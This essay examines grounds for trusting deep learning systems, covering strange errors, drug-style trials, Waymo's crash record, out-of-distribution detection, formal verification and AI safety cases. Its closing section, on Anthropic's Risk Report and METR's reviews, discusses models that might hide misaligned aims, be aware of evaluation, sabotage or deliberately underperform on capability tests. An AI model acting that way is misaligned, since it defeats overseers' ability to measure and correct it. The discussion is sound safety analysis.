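Scientists rely on thermometers and on one another without checking every result. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) concludes that their reasons for doing so don't apply to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle knocks an electron off an atom of gas, that electron knocks off more, and the device registers the resulting charge. Physical laws make this happen whenever the voltage is high enough. Users don't need to understand the physics, just as alchemists could use litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. But a trained network that diagnoses a disease is a mathematical function, and no such physical process connects its output to the disease. Scientists trust a computer simulation because they chose its equations and know when those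 equations apply, whereas nobody chose the rules inside a trained network.

Duede also argues that we cannot trust a network as we trust an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it, but only if somebody has checked the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can check them as they would check a proof.

Duede thinks the network's own record isn't enough either, partly because training is underspecified and partly because some data have "fat tails", meaning that extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve. A value more than six standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve turns up about once in 500 million draws. On the Cauchy distribution, one of his examples, about one draw in ten is more than six units of scale from the centre.

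Fat tails don't weaken the estimate of a classifier's average accuracy, because the margin of error for a share of correct labels is valid for any distribution. They matter when some mistakes are vastly more harmful than others, or when a user wants to know how the classifier handles a particular kind of extreme case. So this part of Duede's argument is a reason to doubt a record for some purposes, but not as an estimate of average accuracy.

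Duede thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on deep learning, and that the justification will come from new methods of experimenting on the networks themselves.

### Errors that no person would make

If an oncologist makes the right decision about chemotherapy for 950 patients in 1,000, a model makes the right one for 990, and they disagree about a new patient, a reliabilist should side with the model. But Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that counting errors isn't enough. They borrow Paul Humphreys's thought experiment about a man called Roger, who nearly always recognises pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. Even very rare mistakes of this kind would make us doubt that Roger knew what cubes were.

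Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it comes from something in the input that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find it radically wrong. Strange errors can happen without an attacker. Researchers have collected ordinary, unaltered photographs that make standard image classifiers fail badly.

How much this should matter to a patient depends partly on how much harm each mistake does. The oncologist makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 patients and the model makes 10, so the model does more harm overall only if its average mistake is more than five times as bad. If half of the model's mistakes are ordinary ones, as bad as the oncologist's, the strange half would have to be more than nine times as bad on average. That is possible in medicine, and a count of errors wouldn't reveal it.

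Strange errors also make it harder to judge when to rely on a system. People have a rough idea of which cases are difficult for a doctor, but much less idea of which are difficult for a network. Vandenburgh replies that human errors can look strange too, such as mistaking a painted façade for a barn, and that what matters is how likely people are to encounter the error. He is right about the risk of any one error, but people usually have some idea of where a doctor's errors are likely, which helps them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

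Humphreys suggests accepting only models whose errors never exceed a certain degree of strangeness. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that no amount of testing could confirm that a model meets this condition, because it applies to every possible input. The rule might also make users give up an accurate model with a few strange errors for a less accurate one with ordinary errors.

### Testing AI like a drug

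The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known defence of unexplained AI in 2019, arguing that medical AI could earn trust through randomised trials, as unexplained drugs do. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski examine what the trials contribute.

They draw on London's work with Jonathan Kimmelman, which describes drug development as a search for the conditions under which a molecule does more good than harm. Because a molecule alone isn't a treatment, researchers vary the dose, the timing, the kinds of patient and the other drugs given with it to find the best combination and learn where the benefit stops. The resulting description supports two kinds of trust. It gives grounds for expecting the drug to work under the conditions described, and a doctor can use it to judge whether a new patient is similar enough to those described.

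Ratti and Zuchowski propose a matching description for AI systems that covers the intended users, the hardware and software, the source and quality of the input data, the performance measures, and the intended use. If the fourth hospital had such a description, it could compare its own scanners and patients with those in the test before using the classifier.

Some medical AI has already gone through trials like those for drugs. One Swedish trial, which Ratti and Zuchowski discuss, randomly assigned 80,033 women who came for breast screening to either two human readers or a human reader with an AI system. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection in the two groups and much less work for staff in the AI group. The trial measured how people and the system performed together in actual use, which a held-out test does not do.

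The comparison with drugs is weaker in other respects. A tablet contains the same molecule next year, whereas a developer may update an AI system every few weeks. A classifier, unlike a drug, can also succeed by recognising which hospital a patient is in, and a randomised trial at that hospital would count those results as successes. Drugs face variation between hospitals too, because patients' bodies differ, but the machines and routines that produce an X-ray can change overnight.

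In medicine, too, a good trial may miss a limit on safe use. US regulators approved the painkiller rofecoxib in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found more heart attacks and strokes, mainly in patients who had taken it for over 18 months. Doctors therefore keep watching for harm after a drug's approval. The comparison supports trusting an unexplained AI system under carefully described conditions and with continued monitoring, but not trusting one because of a good test score.

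### Where a self-driving car may drive

Makers of self-driving cars state an operational design domain for each car, which is the set of conditions in which they intend it to drive itself, such as particular districts, kinds of road, speeds and weather. Outside that domain, a car without a human driver should refuse the trip or stop safely.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its crash record. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports.

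| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |

Three crashes are a small number, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference from 58. If we allow for random variation in Waymo's count, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between about 85% and 99%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

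These figures are strong evidence about how the cars drive on the streets they use. According to an earlier version of the company's page, Waymo uses human crash rates on surface streets, which leaves out motorways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The record therefore gives little reason to trust the same car on an unmapped mountain road in snow. It also combines many versions of the software, so it supports trust in today's version only if Waymo's updates rarely make the driving worse.

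The record is still too short to show much about deaths. Fatal crashes happen on American roads roughly once per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo had had no fatal crashes in its 271 million miles, the rule of three would only give an upper limit of about one per 90 million miles.

Engineers in other fields demand much greater reliability. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) gives a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour as the requirement for critical systems, and judges that AI components alone can't currently guarantee it. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes in 271 million miles. If they averaged 20 miles an hour, that would be about 2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, roughly twenty times the required rate. Other drivers may have caused some of those crashes, and human drivers would have had about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers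 and still fall short of the standard for an aircraft's controls.

A car can also fail inside its stated domain. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup was facing one way and moving another, and it recalled the software on 444 cars. The weather and the road were within the domain, which did not exclude badly towed trucks. Unlike human drivers, cars in a fleet run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake at the same time, as the second crash illustrates.

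### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Designers can't list every unusual situation in advance, so they may have the system detect them and abstain, either by handing the case to a person or by doing something safe. The simplest method uses the probability that a classifier assigns to its answer. For example, an X-ray classifier could abstain on any image for which its highest probability is below 90%.

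Rejecting inputs on which a network has low confidence fails when the network is confident about something unlike its training data. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that, for a common type of network, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers pushes the network's confidence towards 100%. Real images can't get brighter without limit, but the result shows that nothing in the design makes confidence fall as inputs become less familiar. Another method trains a separate model to estimate how probable each image is, and rejects improbable ones. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on.

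Better detectors exist, but even a good one misses some unfamiliar inputs and rejects some familiar ones. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, 20 of them unfamiliar to its classifier. The classifier is right about 95% of the familiar images and half of the unfamiliar ones, so it makes about 59 mistakes. A detector that catches 90% of the unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects 5% of the familiar ones would send 67 images to a radiologist, only 18 of them unfamiliar. The classifier would label the other 933 and make about 48 mistakes, nearly all on familiar images.

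So the detector removes most of the danger from unfamiliar images, but it does little about ordinary errors. Testers also measured its 90% only on the kinds of unfamiliar image they had collected, and a new kind may be harder to catch. Nor can the detector catch an image whose meaning has changed but whose appearance hasn't. For example, it would not flag the X-rays of Vandenburgh's SARS patients as unfamiliar, and the classifier would mistake them for COVID-19.

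Abstaining also has to be safe, which depends on how many systems do it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm. This had worked well for single cars, but during the power cut so many sent requests at once that the workers fell behind, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

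### Proofs that cover a whole region

Formal verification gives a guarantee for every input in a stated region, including the ones nobody tried. Take a tiny network with one input *x* and two inner units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = 1 − h₁ − h₂

Suppose the network approves a request when *y* is above 0.7, and we want to prove that it approves every *x* from 0.4 to 0.6. We can do this by working out the range of each unit, whereas testing even a million values would leave gaps between them. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.2, so *y* is at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. This bound is too low to prove approval because it allows for both units being at 0.2 together, which never happens. So we split the region at 0.5. In the lower half h₁ is always 0, and in the upper half h₂ is always 0, so *y* is at least 0.8 in both halves. The network therefore approves every value in the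 region.

The difficulty is the number of pieces. Each unit may be on in one part of the region and off in another, so 300 units could in principle require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verification programs avoid most of these by finding tighter bounds before they split the problem into cases.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied one such program to networks of 300 units that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network receives only five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so researchers can state a requirement exactly. For example, a network must never advise a certain turn when the other aircraft is within given distances and angles. The program proved that some requirements held and found inputs that violated others. Tools have improved greatly since then, and their annual competition has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million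 weights, though the tests covered only small changes to particular pictures. The largest language models with published weights have about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

Besides size, another obstacle is defining what to verify. To verify that a classifier recognises COVID-19 in every X-ray from a certain scanner, someone would have to define mathematically which images those are and which of them show the disease. Nobody can, so researchers usually verify stability, meaning that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set limit. A stable label can still be wrong, and even if researchers verify stability around each of 1,000 test images, they still need sampling statistics to draw any conclusion about the next patient.

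Verification is therefore most useful where engineers can write the requirement in terms of the inputs, as with the aircraft. Unlike testing, it could also confirm a limit on strange errors, but only if someone could define strangeness as exactly as a distance or an angle.

### Arguing that a general-purpose model is safe

A self-driving taxi company can decide not to drive in snow. A chatbot company can forbid some uses, but people can still type anything, in any language, and connect the model to tools its developer has never seen. This makes the chatbot's operating conditions very hard to state, let alone test.

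Developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose and setting. Such arguments are well established in aviation, rail and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional safety cases are mostly deductive. Engineers list the hazards, show that the design deals with each one, and conclude that the whole system is acceptably safe. The conclusion follows if the list is complete and the design does deal with every hazard on it.

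A list of operating conditions can't be complete for general-purpose AI, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There may also be no agreed right answers to test against, so evaluators often argue that the model is no worse than what people use now. And a supplier may change its model without telling the companies that build on it. The reasoning therefore shifts towards induction, as Lee and colleagues put it, in which the evidence makes the conclusion probable but doesn't guarantee it.

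Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an argument of this kind. One of its main claims is that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown to the company. Four weaker claims support this one. They rest on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how these particular models were trained, and tests of their alignment.

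Four such claims provide weaker support together if they could all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if the odds of misalignment start even and each line of evidence cuts them to a third, four independent lines lower the probability from 50% to about 1%. If a model that hid its aims well would make all four misleading, they may be worth little more than one, which leaves the probability near 25%. Evaluation awareness is one possible shared cause of error, since it could affect both the tests of the new models and the record of the old ones.

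The generality problem also applies to the argument from earlier models. A new model belongs to the class "models made by Anthropic", whose record may be reassuring, and to the class "models with these abilities", which may have no record. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from these models was indeed low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review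 was fairly brief and relied only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

So the reviewers accepted the conclusion without accepting much of the argument for it. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, its motives don't matter for this purpose. That is a good reason for trust, but it applies only up to a certain level of ability, and someone has to measure that level. A model that deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous skills would make this harder, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

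According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from two of its models was very low, and that the same assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. That scope resembles a self-driving car's operational design domain, but it specifies which models the assessment covers rather than which roads the car is designed to drive on.

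That boundary is hard to track when abilities grow quickly. In November 2026 METR reviewed another part of the August report, on the danger of AI systems automating AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
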